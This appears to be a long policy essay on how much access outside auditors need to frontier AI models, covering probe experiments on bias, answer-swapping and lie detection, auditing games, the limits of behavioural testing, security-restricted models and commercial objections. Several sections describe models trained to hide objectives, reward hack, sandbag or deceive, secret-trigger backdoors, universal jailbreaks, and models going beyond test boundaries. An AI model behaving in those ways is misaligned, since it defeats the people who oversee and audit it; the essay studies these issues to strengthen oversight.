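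Transluce takes a similar view of its own role, stating that embedded assessments "cannot supplant other forms of public transparency, accountability, and oversight". It promised to continue its fully public research and to support wider access for others. At little cost, the companies could release the test and as many transcripts as security allows after each embedded study, and give several uninvolved groups enough free access to repeat the study on the released model.

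## An experiment on how much access an audit needs

Embedded evaluators get deep access, but developers admit only a few. Many more researchers could do useful audits if extra queries made up for shallower access. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) tests this idea on three kinds of audit. Extra queries mattered more than access for measuring unfairness, and they partly made up for shallower access in detecting lies. They helped catch a developer who swaps a model's answers only if the auditor could see more than the model's predictions.

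### A neural network in the auditor's place

Real audits are hard to compare because they differ in the model, the people and the time. Goyal and colleagues therefore used a probe, here a small neural network, in place of the auditor. They varied three resources:

- **Access** is what the probe receives from the model, from the bare output up to the model's hidden layers (the successive stages of its internal computation). Each level includes the ones below it.
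- **Data** is the number of queries or example replies.
- **Compute** is the size of the probe, measured by its number of adjustable parameters.

They trained a probe for every combination of the three and scored it on examples held out of its training. They ran each combination 64 times to account for random variation. Then they drew level curves, which connect combinations with equal scores, as a contour line on a map connects places of equal height. If one curve passes through both "little access, much data" and "much access, little data", an auditor can trade one resource for the other. If no amount of data raises a low-access probe to the score on a curve, the auditor needs more access to reach that score.

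### Measuring a fairness gap

A fairness gap is the difference between a model's average predictions for two groups. If a model recommends 60% of one group and 45% of another, the gap is 0.15. Goyal and colleagues trained 1,650 small classifiers, programs that sort inputs into two classes, on artificial data with a wide range of gaps. Each probe estimated a classifier's gap from 4 to 100 queries and the classifier's responses, with half the queries from each group. They trained the probes on 1,155 classifiers and used 253 others for the final test.

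The score was the mean absolute error, the average distance between the estimate and the true gap. If a probe estimates 0.12 for one model and 0.20 for another, and both have a true gap of 0.15, the errors are 0.03 and 0.05 and their mean is 0.04.

More queries cut the error by 0.04 to 0.10 for probes with at least 10,000 parameters. A larger probe cut it by 0.02 to 0.10, but more access cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03. With 100 queries and a large probe, the classifier's predictions alone gave a fairly accurate estimate.

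This makes sense because the gap is a difference in the model's outputs, and chance is the main obstacle to measuring it. If a model recommends about half the applicants in each group, chance typically shifts the measured gap by about 10 percentage points with 50 applicants per group, but only about one point with 5,000. The dialect team from the earlier example therefore needs many queries much more than activations.

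The evidence that compute helps is less convincing. Each probe's input grew with the number of queries, so the smallest probes had layers only one or two neurons wide when they received 50 or 100 queries. Some of the improvement came from making the probe big enough to handle its input. An auditor can also subtract one average from another, which requires no probe.

### Catching swapped answers

A developer could cheat in an audit by returning the model's answer to a different query, for example to hide a biased decision. Goyal and colleagues simulated this with 1,500 small classifiers. For each query, they created one honest record and one swapped record. The swapped record came from a similar input with the opposite prediction but about the same confidence, which made the swap hard to notice.

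They scored the probes by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a probe rates a randomly chosen swapped record as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

Probes that received only the prediction scored about 0.50, regardless of their size or how many queries they had. An auditor can't tell which query a bare yes or no answers without already knowing how the model behaves. On average, the model's raw score added 0.08, the last hidden layer 0.06, the middle layer almost nothing and the first layer 0.05. The first layer is closest to the input, so it probably keeps traces of the input that later layers lose. These gains bring the average to about 0.69, which is far from reliable, although the average includes probes that had just one query per model. Using more than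 about 100 queries per model made little difference.

The value of access also depends on how carefully the developer cheats. When Goyal and colleagues chose the nearest input with the opposite prediction, without matching its confidence, the raw score was enough to catch nearly every swap. A more determined developer might also fake the hidden layers, though Goyal and colleagues think this would be harder because many layers would have to be consistent with each other. An auditor could avoid the problem by running the model on hardware the developer does not control, but the EU Code lets the developer choose an API instead.

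### Detecting lies

For the third audit, Goyal and colleagues used four open-weight language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters: Mistral Small 3.1, Gemma 3, Llama 3.3 and Qwen 2.5. They took the conversations from Liars' Bench, an existing collection. In each conversation, a user asks whether a simple statement is true, and the model has separately been instructed either to be truthful or to deceive. In one example, Llama had been instructed to deceive, so it denied that Bishkek was a city and described it as a Kyrgyz dish.

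The data for each model contained about 450 statements and between 5,000 and 5,400 conversations. The probe received the question and the reply but not the instruction. It was trained on 100 to 3,000 conversations labeled as honest or lying, then tested on detecting lies about statements not in its training data. The table gives the average AUROC over the four models for the largest probe.

| What the probe receives | 100 conversations | 560 | 1,800 | 3,000 |
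|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | 0.698 | 0.806 | 0.850 | 0.863 |
| Text and token probabilities | 0.727 | 0.847 | 0.891 | 0.904 |
| The above and the hidden layer nearest the output | 0.924 | 0.965 | 0.978 | 0.981 |
| The above and five deeper layers | 0.941 | 0.981 | 0.991 | 0.993 |

On the level curve for a score of about 0.85, a probe with token probabilities needs 560 conversations, while a probe with only the text needs 1,800, or about 3.2 times as many. The gap is smaller for a less accurate audit. To score about 0.78, a probe needs 180 conversations with token probabilities and 300 without them, or 1.7 times as many. No number of conversations in the experiment was enough for a probe with only the text to score 0.90.

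More data was an even poorer substitute for access to the hidden layer nearest the output. On average, 3,000 conversations without that layer gave a worse result (0.904) than 100 conversations with it (0.924). Deeper layers added little, and making the probe 25 times larger added at most 0.035.

These averages combine very different results from the four models. On Mistral, 1,000 conversations with token probabilities (0.856) slightly outperformed 100 with the hidden layer (0.849). On Gemma, it took 3,000 conversations with token probabilities (0.932) to match 100 with the hidden layer (0.930). On Llama and Qwen, no number of conversations tested was enough to match the hidden layer. More data could therefore replace access to the hidden layer on only two of the four models in these tests, and Goyal and colleagues warn that a rule on access that suits one model may be wrong for the next.

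Extra data might also help more than the table suggests. By 3,000 conversations, the probes had used all of the roughly 300 statements available for training each model, so the last conversations only added replies about the same statements. An auditor who could write new questions might do better.

Developers could provide much of this benefit without handing over everything inside the model. The experiment summarized each reply's token probabilities in eight numbers. Goyal and colleagues also averaged each hidden layer's activations over the whole reply and compressed the result from at least 5,120 numbers to 256. A developer worried about its trade secrets could offer similar summaries instead of raw activations, though enough of them might still help someone reconstruct part of the model.

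### Lies of a new kind

Goyal and colleagues then tested the same probes on other kinds of lies. In some conversations, a user mentions a harmful purpose and the model falsely denies knowing an answer or picks the wrong one. In others, the model misdescribes its character. With full access and 3,000 conversations, the average AUROC fell from 0.99 on the original kind of lie to 0.67 on the new ones.

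More access sometimes made the results worse. When Llama picked wrong answers for harmful users, probes with text and token probabilities scored 0.570, while probes with full access scored 0.492, no better than chance. But when Qwen falsely denied knowledge, probes with full access scored 0.870, compared with 0.628 for probes with text only. More training data slightly lowered the average score on new lies for probes that used hidden layers.

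This is probably because the probes learned details specific to one kind of lie. They may even have learned to detect the instruction to deceive. The probes never received that instruction, but the model did, so it could have left traces in the hidden layers. Those traces would be absent in a model that deceives people without being told to. Access to activations is therefore most useful to a team that also has examples of many kinds of lies.

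### Limits of a simulated auditor

The scores are a lower bound on what an auditor could achieve with the same resources, because a better method might score higher. This matters most for detecting lies, because the text-only probe used a compressed count of the words in each reply, not their meaning. A person who knew that Bishkek is a city would have caught Llama's lie from the text alone. Most of the lies in the main test were wrong answers to simple factual questions, so a good fact-checker might have beaten the best probe without any special access. Access to hidden layers should be more useful when nobody can check the answer, such as when a model describes its own aims.

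The models are also far from the frontier. The classifiers take five numbers as input, and the language models are open and older than the best closed ones. Goyal and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only one kind of audit on language models and that their curves may not apply to other kinds.

The probes also learned from labelled examples, and in the fairness and swapping tests they trained on more than a thousand similar models. An auditor normally has one model and may not know whether anything is wrong with it. "Compute" also has a narrow meaning here, because the largest probe had only about 200,000 parameters. The experiment does not measure the compute an auditor would need to read transcripts with AI, as METR's team did at OpenAI.

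### Human teams and hidden objectives

Auditing games come closer to the situation of an auditor who doesn't know what the fault is. One group plants a fault in a model, and another tries to find it. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues ran an early game in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained a language model to pursue an objective and conceal it. The objective involved reward hacking, which means getting high scores by exploiting flaws in how training rewards a model. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the objective.

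As Goyal and colleagues describe the game, access to the weights and training data led to the discovery of the objective, while the team limited to an API failed. This is evidence for deeper access, but a single failure could also reflect the team's skill or luck. The comparison also doesn't separate the effect of having the weights from that of having the training data, since a team that can search the data might find the objective there without examining the weights.

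More access helped much less in a game run by the UK's AI Security Institute, the safety research organisation FAR.AI and Anthropic. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) gave auditors five models, some of which had been trained to hide their abilities. The auditors had 160 person-hours, or about one person's work over the Code's usual 20 business days. They could question the models and examine their activations, but they classified only one of the five correctly. With another 80 person-hours and permission to retrain the models, they classified two correctly. Guessing would have got two or three right on average.

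The opposing team had given some of the harmless models odd habits, which caused false alarms when the auditors examined both conversations and activations. Retraining, however, revealed one model the auditors had missed. Taylor and colleagues caution that they had only one team of auditors and too few models to estimate how often each method works. Models that accidentally learn to hide their abilities could also be easier or harder to detect than models trained to do so.

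Sheshadri and colleagues used an AI agent as the auditor to make such comparisons repeatable. They made 56 versions of Llama 3.3, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a subtle preference for Russia's interests. The agent investigated each model and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour, succeeding if at least one was correct. It succeeded in 35.5% of attempts using ordinary chat and in 58.0% with the best black-box tool. White-box tools raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the models easiest to audit, but lowered it by three to four percentage points on models trained more strongly not to confess.

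This seems to contradict the earlier game, where the team with only an API lost. One explanation is that the agent, a small Claude model, often failed to use the evidence. In one case, the white-box tool pointed to features connected with competitive programming, the subject the model was cheating in, but the agent kept asking general questions about coding. A skilled team might have followed the clue. The best black-box tool also required more freedom than a chat product gives, because the agent had to make the model continue raw text outside the chat format. So even when researchers don't need a model's internals, they sometimes need better access than a customer gets.

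### Why a clean test does not prove safety

One clear example is enough to show that a model deceives people, but showing that it never does is much harder. Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, argue that behavioural tests cannot establish the absence of hidden objectives or deception. A model that conceals its objective throughout a test leaves the same record as a model that never had one. They accept that such tests are enough to measure bias or show that a model has a particular ability.

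*Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) makes this argument formally. If a model adapts to being tested, even an exhaustive test may not distinguish it from a model that behaves differently only outside the test, and more queries of the same kind cannot solve this.

More random prompts can help find a rare fault. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) shows that the number needed for a 95% chance of finding a fault is about three divided by the fault's frequency. A fault that appears once in a million prompts takes about three million prompts to find, which would cost $60,000 at two cents each. The same rule applies to an embedded evaluator who samples transcripts. Srivastava also proves, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that no practical black-box test can reliably find a fault that only a secret phrase triggers.

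Srivastava also calculates how many samples a white-box evaluator needs to estimate the risk in actual use, and this number does not grow as the fault becomes rarer in tests. With a probe that correctly identifies 95% of both triggered and normal cases, about 49,000 samples are enough to estimate the risk to within five percentage points with 95% confidence. But besides having access to the model's internals, the white-box evaluator can also use samples from actual use, which the black-box evaluator does not get. A fault that is rare in tests may be common among customers, and a black-box evaluator with their prompts would then find it quickly too. For some faults, records of ordinary use might be more useful to researchers than activations.

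In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), safety engineers Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues applied similar reasoning to Google DeepMind's published argument that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by secretly working against its developer. The argument relied partly on 11 tests of whether the model understood its own situation well enough to do this. Nine of them tested essentially the same thing, whether the model would notice that it had to change a configuration file to finish its task. Barrett and colleagues judged the results to be only weak evidence that the model lacked the awareness it would need to work against its developer in actual use.

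They add that systems capable of severe harm must typically be shown to have a chance of failure of around one in a billion, and no known method can demonstrate this through black-box testing alone. By the same arithmetic as for rare faults, demonstrating it would take about three billion tests without a failure. At two cents each, the tests would cost $60 million for one version of one model, and the result would still depend on the tests resembling actual use. The reviewers found these problems without any special access to the model. Six people worked part-time for three months, mainly from published documents, a resource that Goyal and colleagues did not vary.

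White-box methods do not meet this standard either, and Seth and Sankarapu concede that these methods are not yet mature enough to fill the gap. They propose a voluntary trial in which a developer makes a specific claim, such as that its model refuses to help make biological weapons. The developer would support the claim with a probe, an experiment that switches off parts of the model, and a comparison of the model before and after safety training. An outside verifier would repeat the work in a sealed computing environment that protects the weights, and publish the outcome even if the evidence failed.

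The probe would need an AUROC of at least 0.95. Seth and Sankarapu point to earlier work in which probes caught at least 95% of deceptive replies while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. Even that accuracy could leave an auditor with many false alarms. If one reply in 1,000 were deceptive, such a probe would flag about 1,094 of every 100,000 replies, and only 95 of those would be deceptive.

The lie detection results suggest a more serious problem with the threshold, since probes that averaged 0.99 on one kind of lie averaged 0.67 on others. The proposed trial partly guards against this by giving the verifier control of the test examples, but the verifier would have to include kinds of deception that the developer had not used to train the probe. Otherwise, the probe could pass the trial and still miss them.

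## Models restricted on security grounds

In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI withheld some of their most capable models from the general public because of the models' capabilities in cybersecurity and biology. Researchers can normally pay for at least black-box access to any model a developer sells. For these models, they also had to prove their identity and intended use, and in some cases the US government had input on who got access.

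### One model with two sets of safeguards

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November 2026. They are the same underlying model with different safeguards (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Anyone can use Fable, which has strong protections against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. Organisations that do security work or biomedical research can apply for access to Mythos, which has fewer protections.

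Much of this protection is outside the model. Classifiers, which are separate AI systems, screen requests and stop the main model from answering those that look dangerous. When Anthropic launched the first Fable model in June, it passed flagged requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and told the user each time. Anthropic reported that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions.

The dialect team from the earlier example would therefore lose almost nothing by using Fable, because its job applications have nothing to do with hacking or viruses. Even on a test of scientific tasks, Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports scores of 74.6% for Fable 5.2 and 75.3% for Mythos 5.2. But a team that wants to know how much the model could help an attacker cannot find out from Fable. If the classifiers pass the team's hardest questions to a weaker model, the team measures that model instead. It can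 discard those answers, but then it has no data on the subject it wanted to study.

### Who can get Mythos

Security researchers apply through a scheme whose rules are in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026). It has three tiers.

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work covered | Defensive work, such as analysing malware and confirming vulnerabilities | Authorised attacks on systems, and building the tools for them | Authorised attacks on critical infrastructure |
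| Who can apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
| Users per organisation | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, but currently longer | None |

A university can apply as an organisation, and an independent researcher can apply alone for Defense Access with a passport or other photo ID. Rejected applicants can reapply after a week. Anthropic normally keeps Mythos traffic for 30 days to check for misuse. Participants must replace their API keys at least every seven days, and Anthropic will stop accepting long-lived keys from 15 December 2026. These rules are much clearer than those of Anthropic's research credit programme, which does not reply to rejected applicants.

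But the scheme is meant for people who use the model for security work, and it is poorly suited to research on the model itself. Standard approval covers work on an organisation's own code, products and infrastructure, plus independent bug hunting. Suppose the cyber team from the earlier example applies through its university. It could probably get Defense Access and try Mythos on a practice network it owns. But the team needs to ask for working attack programs, which fall under Red Team Access. Anthropic wrote the evidence requirements for that tier for company testing teams, commercial testing firms and government teams. The closest fit is the route for company teams, which requires proof such as a recognised security certificate or a paid bug bounty that has run for a year. A computer science department may have trouble producing such proof. If the team were admitted, the full usage policy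 would still apply, and Anthropic could withdraw access at its sole discretion if it saw activity that broke its policies.

Biologists have waited longer for access to Mythos. In August, Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists* offered researchers in any field up to $50,000 in credits per project, but those in biology and chemistry could use only the Opus models for their work. Some of them have since gained access to Mythos through a Life Sciences Verification Program.

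Academics in other fields have no programme to apply to. Some, such as linguists, don't need one, but alignment researchers might. A team that studies deception could ask the model to fix a piece of software and then check whether the model secretly left a weakness in the code. Fable's classifiers might wrongly flag this as hacking. The team is not protecting its own systems or developing a drug, so neither programme obviously covers its work.

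### How the restrictions began

Anthropic first restricted a model in this series in April 2026, when it released Claude Mythos Preview only to a limited group of security teams and providers of critical software through Project Glasswing. It later extended the project to about 150 more organisations in over fifteen countries. The first Cyber Verification Program also started in April, but it covered only weaker models and had a single level of access. Anthropic added the three tiers and Mythos to the program in October (*Expanding the Cyber Verification Program*, 2026).

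OpenAI had criticised the limits on Mythos, but on 30 April it restricted its own cybersecurity model, GPT-5.4-Cyber, to verified defenders, according to the security newsletter AppSec Santa (2026). The terms of its scheme, Trusted Access for Cyber, let customers use the model only for their own staff and for approved purposes. OpenAI says that its ban on cyber abuse does not cover benign research and education that cause no real-world harm. That wording suits academics better than Anthropic's does. Still, a scientist's best question often comes up halfway through a project, after OpenAI has approved the model's use for a different purpose.

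Under OpenAI's *Trusted access for biology research*, applicants need a verifiable identity and affiliation, and a research purpose that matches their institution's mission. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* describes a related scheme open only to select institutions that have service agreements with the company. OpenAI looks at their biosafety and security controls, among other things. A university hospital would easily pass the mission test, but a small AI safety non-profit that wants to measure how much the model could help a novice do dangerous biology might not. Yet the EU Code calls for outsiders to measure this kind of risk.

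### The White House and the access lists

In early June Anthropic released Fable 5 to everyone and Mythos 5 to its Glasswing partners. On 12 June the Trump administration, citing national security, ordered the company to withdraw access, and Anthropic suspended both models. About two weeks later the government let Anthropic give more than 100 "trusted" American organisations access to Mythos 5 (The News International, *US approves Anthropic's Mythos AI for over 100 organizations*, 2026). Anthropic has since restored access to Fable 5.

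Fable 5 was the version with the safeguards on. Any team that had begun studying it lost access within days of its launch, and no research agreement with Anthropic could have prevented that.

By one account, the government's role grew in July. Constantin (2026), in *The White House is now deciding who gets access*, relayed a CNBC report that the administration was dictating which companies could use new frontier models from Anthropic and OpenAI. The partner lists for Glasswing and for Daybreak, OpenAI's equivalent, now needed government approval through a programme called Gold Eagle. The White House called participation "voluntary", but CNBC's sources disagreed.

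CNBC relied on two unnamed people, which would be weak evidence on its own, but Anthropic has confirmed part of the account. In September, Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* described a biology programme developed in partnership with the US government. Anthropic also limited its then-current Mythos model to a set of American organisations while it coordinated with the government on admitting others, at home and abroad. It now reviews every application for Specialized Access together with the government. It describes no such review for the two lower tiers, so by the autumn officials were probably not approving every user. Calling the arrangement "voluntary" is still generous, because the government had already shown in June that it could get the models switched off.

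### Who tests first, the Americans or the British

On 22 September Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. The UK AI Security Institute had typically tested such models before release, but the White House had asked both companies to withhold these models from the institute until American authorities had tested them, according to a *Politico* story summarised by Kelly (2026) in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. The Office of the National Cyber Director made the request. A senior US official said that the companies were American and that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model that comes out". Neither company answered Kelly's questions before publication.

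The models were already on sale when the story appeared, so the institute could have bought the same access as any customer, but it had lost the chance to find faults before the public did.

The British institute's record suggests that it is worth letting it test models before release. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* reports that the American and British institutes found a range of vulnerabilities in early versions of the company's classifiers, which Anthropic then used to improve them. Before the June launch, Anthropic ran a bug bounty for more than 1,000 hours, and no one found a universal jailbreak, a single method that defeats the safeguards for almost any request. Other outside testers also failed on long tasks, but the British institute made progress towards a universal jailbreak in a brief testing window. An American-first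 rule does little harm if the British institute can still test the model before release, but if the American review uses up all the time, the developer loses one of its best testers.

The hold either did not apply to every later model or did not last. Two December reports from the UK institute show that it still had privileged access. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* includes results from a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2, so Anthropic must have shared that model early. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* covers tests of two OpenAI models with their safeguards off, which an ordinary customer could not have run. GPT-6.2 Astra had been on sale for about two weeks when that report was published, so it is unclear from the report whether the institute had the model before its release.

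### The case for keeping people out

The second December report also strengthens the case for restriction. Both OpenAI models broke into the institute's hardest simulated company network in every completed run. Until April, no model had beaten even the institute's small, weakly defended network. Anyone who could use these models without safeguards would have a capable attacker. Anthropic points out that the abilities a security team uses to find and fix a flaw also help a criminal exploit it.

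Researchers who measure the harm a model could do need the same helpful-only version that criminals would want. Wrongly granting access can also do more harm than wrongly delaying it. A delayed researcher loses some months of work, but if a developer admits the wrong person and a hospital's systems go down as a result, patients may die.

According to Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026), Project Glasswing gave defenders time to repair their software before similar models went on general sale or reached criminals. If that is right, a restriction is worthwhile even if it lasts only until the most important systems are repaired.

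Honest researchers add to the risk too, because each new account gives attackers another way to reach the model. Suppose each outside account has an independent 1% chance per year of being compromised, through a stolen key or a bribed assistant. The chance of at least one leak in a year is then about 3% with three accounts and 63% with 100, even if every researcher is equally trustworthy. The 1% is only an illustration, but attackers did steal one of METR's API keys, and METR is far more careful than a typical university department. The model may also cause trouble without any theft, as when OpenAI's models went beyond the boundaries of tests at two outside partners.

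### Vetting, logging and supervised hardware

Giving researchers access through an API is less risky than giving them the weights. A developer that notices strange activity on an account can close it within minutes, but it cannot recall a stolen copy of the weights. The developer can also monitor what a thief does with a researcher's login. Some danger remains, since a few hours may be enough for one serious attack, but 100 stolen logins could do less damage than a single theft of weights.

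Developers already accept much of this risk for paying customers. Anthropic sets no default limit on how many people in an organisation can use Mythos under Defense Access, and it aims to approve applicants in two days. It can hardly argue that giving ten vetted academics the same access would be too dangerous. This argument does not apply to helpful-only models, because Anthropic blocks some requests in every tier of its programme and a helpful-only model would attempt them all.

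Vetting also provides limited assurance. Claude's safeguards blocked the writer of the AppSec Santa newsletter one morning, and Anthropic approved the writer for its verification programme that afternoon. Such a quick check can establish who somebody is and perhaps where they work, but not what they will do next month. Slower checks, such as those Red Team Access requires, are more informative but favour large institutions that hold certificates.

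For the most dangerous versions, researchers could work on the developer's premises or on computers it supplies, as METR's team does at Anthropic. An evaluator in a supervised room can see a harmful answer without taking a copy away, and a machine with no internet connection also confines a model that tries to act on its own. However, only people who can travel and stay for weeks can take part, which might exclude a doctoral student in Vienna whose teaching duties leave time for only three days in San Francisco.

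Logging allows more people to have access, but it lets the company under study see the research. For Mythos-class models, Anthropic keeps traffic for 30 days, records each time a person looks at it, and promises to use it only for safety purposes. Even so, an evaluator may not want the developer to read a new test before the results are out. Anthropic is developing a partial solution called Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, in which customers store their own prompts and responses, automated monitoring searches them for misuse, and the customer normally does any human review. Evaluators could use the same arrangement to keep their methods private. However, a dishonest evaluator would then be reviewing alerts about their own use, so a university's security office or another third party would have to do the review.

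A developer could also run experiments for researchers and return only the results. Anthropic already sells Mythos in a similar way to companies it doesn't want to give direct access. Anthropic argues that access is riskiest when users can steer the model, and much less risky when they receive only a specific product, such as a software patch. Some of its partners' customers therefore use tools that run Mythos in the background. For an experiment, the cyber team would submit 1,000 requests to be run on the model without safeguards, an automatic grader would check which answers worked, and the team would receive the success rate but none of the attack programs. This is enough to compare two versions of a model, but it is poor for exploratory work, where researchers have to read the answers to learn what to count. The team would also have to trust the grader.

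### How the restrictions fit the Code

Both companies have signed the EU Code. Anthropic would fall short if it offered only Fable 5.2 to a cyber evaluator admitted under Measure 3.5, because the duty covers the version with the fewest safeguards as well as the one on general sale. If Anthropic admits no European customers to Mythos 5.2, it could argue that Mythos is not on the EU market, but Mythos is the same model as Fable.

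That version may have fewer safeguards than Mythos. The Code does not oblige a developer to create such a version, but Anthropic tested Mythos 5.1 with its cybersecurity safeguards off, so its staff have had one. If the safeguards are separate classifiers, a developer can switch them off for one account without retraining. The model's own tendency to refuse would remain, and removing it takes more work.

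The security argument does not exempt a signatory from this duty, because the Code's exemption is for models that are no riskier than an existing one, not for especially dangerous models. The argument does justify stricter terms and fewer evaluators for the riskiest access. Anthropic could, for example, admit only three teams to a version without classifiers and have them use it in a locked room. If each person with that access adds to the risk, three may well be a reasonable number. Admitting no teams would not be reasonable, and neither would setting conditions that only a security company could meet, because the Code is meant to admit qualified academics too.

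Two of the commercial rules would need to change for evaluators. Anthropic can withdraw Mythos when it sees a breach of its usage policy, but testing a model for dangerous abilities usually means breaking that policy, and the Code forbids retaliation against evaluators who meet its conditions. The 30-day log is easier to defend, because searching the log for misuse after a model's release probably falls within the analysis of results that the Code allows. Before release, Anthropic would need the evaluators' permission to keep the log.

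American control of access is much harder to reconcile with the Code, which gives no foreign government a veto over a signatory's evaluators. Suppose Anthropic accepts a university team from Vienna and the US government objects. The company cannot defy an export control, and the AI Office has no power over the White House. The office could still require Anthropic to explain which evaluators it turned away and why. It could also ask for a substitute, such as running the team's tests on machines in the United States and sending back only the scores. The US government might refuse that too. In September it asked the developers to delay access for a close ally's official institute, which has far more influence than a university team.

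## Commercial objections to research access

Developers also have commercial reasons to restrict access. A rival could use a model's answers to copy it cheaply, and scientists who use the model may be seeking results that the developer wants to publish itself. Scientists similarly worry that the developer will learn from their unpublished work and publish first.

### Copying a model through its answers

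A company can distil a stronger model without access to its weights. It might send the model 100,000 programming tasks, collect the answers and train its own model to produce them. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) acknowledges that developers routinely distil their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. The complaints are about companies that distil a competitor's model without permission.

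A chain of thought is better training material than a bare answer because it shows the steps that lead to the answer. When OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024, it gave competitive advantage as one reason for hiding the raw chain of thought. A rival can still ask a model to explain its answer step by step, so hiding the original reasoning makes copying harder but does not prevent it.

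Hidden reasoning also makes research harder. The cyber team from the earlier example learned from the model's chain of thought that it treated each piece of an attack as an ordinary programming task. A two-sentence summary could easily have left that out.

In January 2025 OpenAI told the *Financial Times* that it had seen some evidence of distillation and suspected the Chinese developer DeepSeek. DeepSeek later told the reviewers of its paper in *Nature* that its R1 model had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models, though its web training data would have included some AI-generated text.

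Anthropic made a more detailed complaint in February 2026. It accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese developers, Moonshot and MiniMax, of generating more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. *Anthropic Caught DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, and MiniMax Distilling Claude at Scale* breaks down the figures:

| Company | Exchanges | Main target |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | More than 150,000 | Reasoning and chains of thought |
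| Moonshot | More than 3.4 million | Reasoning by agents, use of tools, programming |
| MiniMax | More than 13 million | Programming by agents, coordination of tools |

These are Anthropic's own figures about its competitors, and they measure the number of exchanges rather than how much the three companies' models improved as a result.

### Whether researchers add to the risk

By Anthropic's figures, the fraudulent accounts averaged fewer than 700 exchanges each. The dialect team could send 50,000 job applications on a single $1,000 grant, about 75 times as many. An honest study can therefore look more suspicious than a copier's account if the developer only counts queries. One hundred studies of that size would produce 5 million exchanges, almost a third of the total in Anthropic's complaint.

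But the dialect team's exchanges would be nearly useless to someone trying to copy the model, because they are all small variations on the same few job applications. The developer also knows who the team is, where it works and what it has agreed to, but knows none of this about someone using a false name and a proxy service. A rival that can open thousands of paid accounts has little reason to recruit a researcher. Giving vetted researchers ordinary black-box access therefore adds very little to the risk the developer already takes with its customers.

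The objection is much stronger for raw chains of thought, which customers often cannot see. Just three teams making 50,000 queries each would match DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges. If those teams had full chains of thought on a wide range of hard problems, a rival that stole their files might get better training material than it could buy.

Developers can reduce the risk of distillation without hiding the chains of thought from everyone. A team studying how a model gets around its safeguards may need to read 500 of them closely, which it could do on a secure computer. A team that needs to search a million could send its search program to the developer and receive only the counts. Signatories to the EU Code have already committed to giving evaluators the chains of thought, so they can argue about how to provide them but can't cite distillation as a reason to withhold them altogether.

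### The Navier–Stokes dispute

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. Mathematicians had long wondered whether a flow that starts smoothly could reach infinite speed in a finite time. In September 2026 OpenAI published a computer-checked proof that it could, if a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University had been working on closely related questions with Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and had been putting drafts into Codex, OpenAI's programming tool.

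The dispute depends largely on dates, which come from Live Science's *'Why would you ruin your career?'*, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) and Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. May Have Solved a Longstanding Math Problem With a Million-Dollar Prize*.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 15 August | Buckmaster and Alpöge obtain a blowup, with a smooth outside force, for the Euler equations, a simpler relative of Navier–Stokes |
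| 28 August | OpenAI begins training a new internal model |
| 1 September | OpenAI hears rumours that two famous problems have fallen, and sets its agents to work |
| 5 September | The agents solve Navier–Stokes after about 88 hours |
| 6 September | OpenAI and Buckmaster discuss how to announce their results |
| 8 September | OpenAI publishes its proof and says it did not see the pair's work |
| 9 September | OpenAI issues a stronger denial |

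Buckmaster was suspicious because OpenAI's proof used an outside force. Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, two mathematicians in Madrid, had developed that approach, and he knew of almost nobody else pursuing it. He asked OpenAI whether it had trained the model on his Codex sessions and says he got no answer. He said he was not accusing anyone, and called for an independent investigation.

OpenAI has a reasonable reply about the method. The official problem has four versions, two of which allow an outside force, and the company says it assigned agents to all four. Its agents also solved the Euler problem without an outside force, whereas Buckmaster and Alpöge had solved it with one. If the agents had copied the pair's drafts, they would more likely have produced the same result.

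OpenAI's statements about data are harder to assess. On 8 September it said that no researcher or agent had seen the pair's work and that nobody had accessed specific user data. It added that it could not rule out that "de-identified data" from their use of its products had helped improve its models. A day later it told the *New York Times* that it was "impossible" for Buckmaster's Codex prompts of the last two months to have influenced the system. That period includes the August breakthrough but not all the earlier work, and Buckmaster had used Codex throughout the project. Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, has said that the company uses feedback and de-identified data to improve ChatGPT and Codex, as every such company does, according to *your data never left your computer* (2026).

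Another mathematician, Andreas Thom, had already had trouble getting a complete answer. He and a colleague in Dresden had spent months working on a problem in ChatGPT before OpenAI produced a proof in the same area. According to Notebookcheck, Thom asked whether their conversations had entered the training data and whether the system could access them while working on the proof. OpenAI replied in one line that this had not happened. Thom argues that the reply addressed only direct access, and now calls it dishonest.

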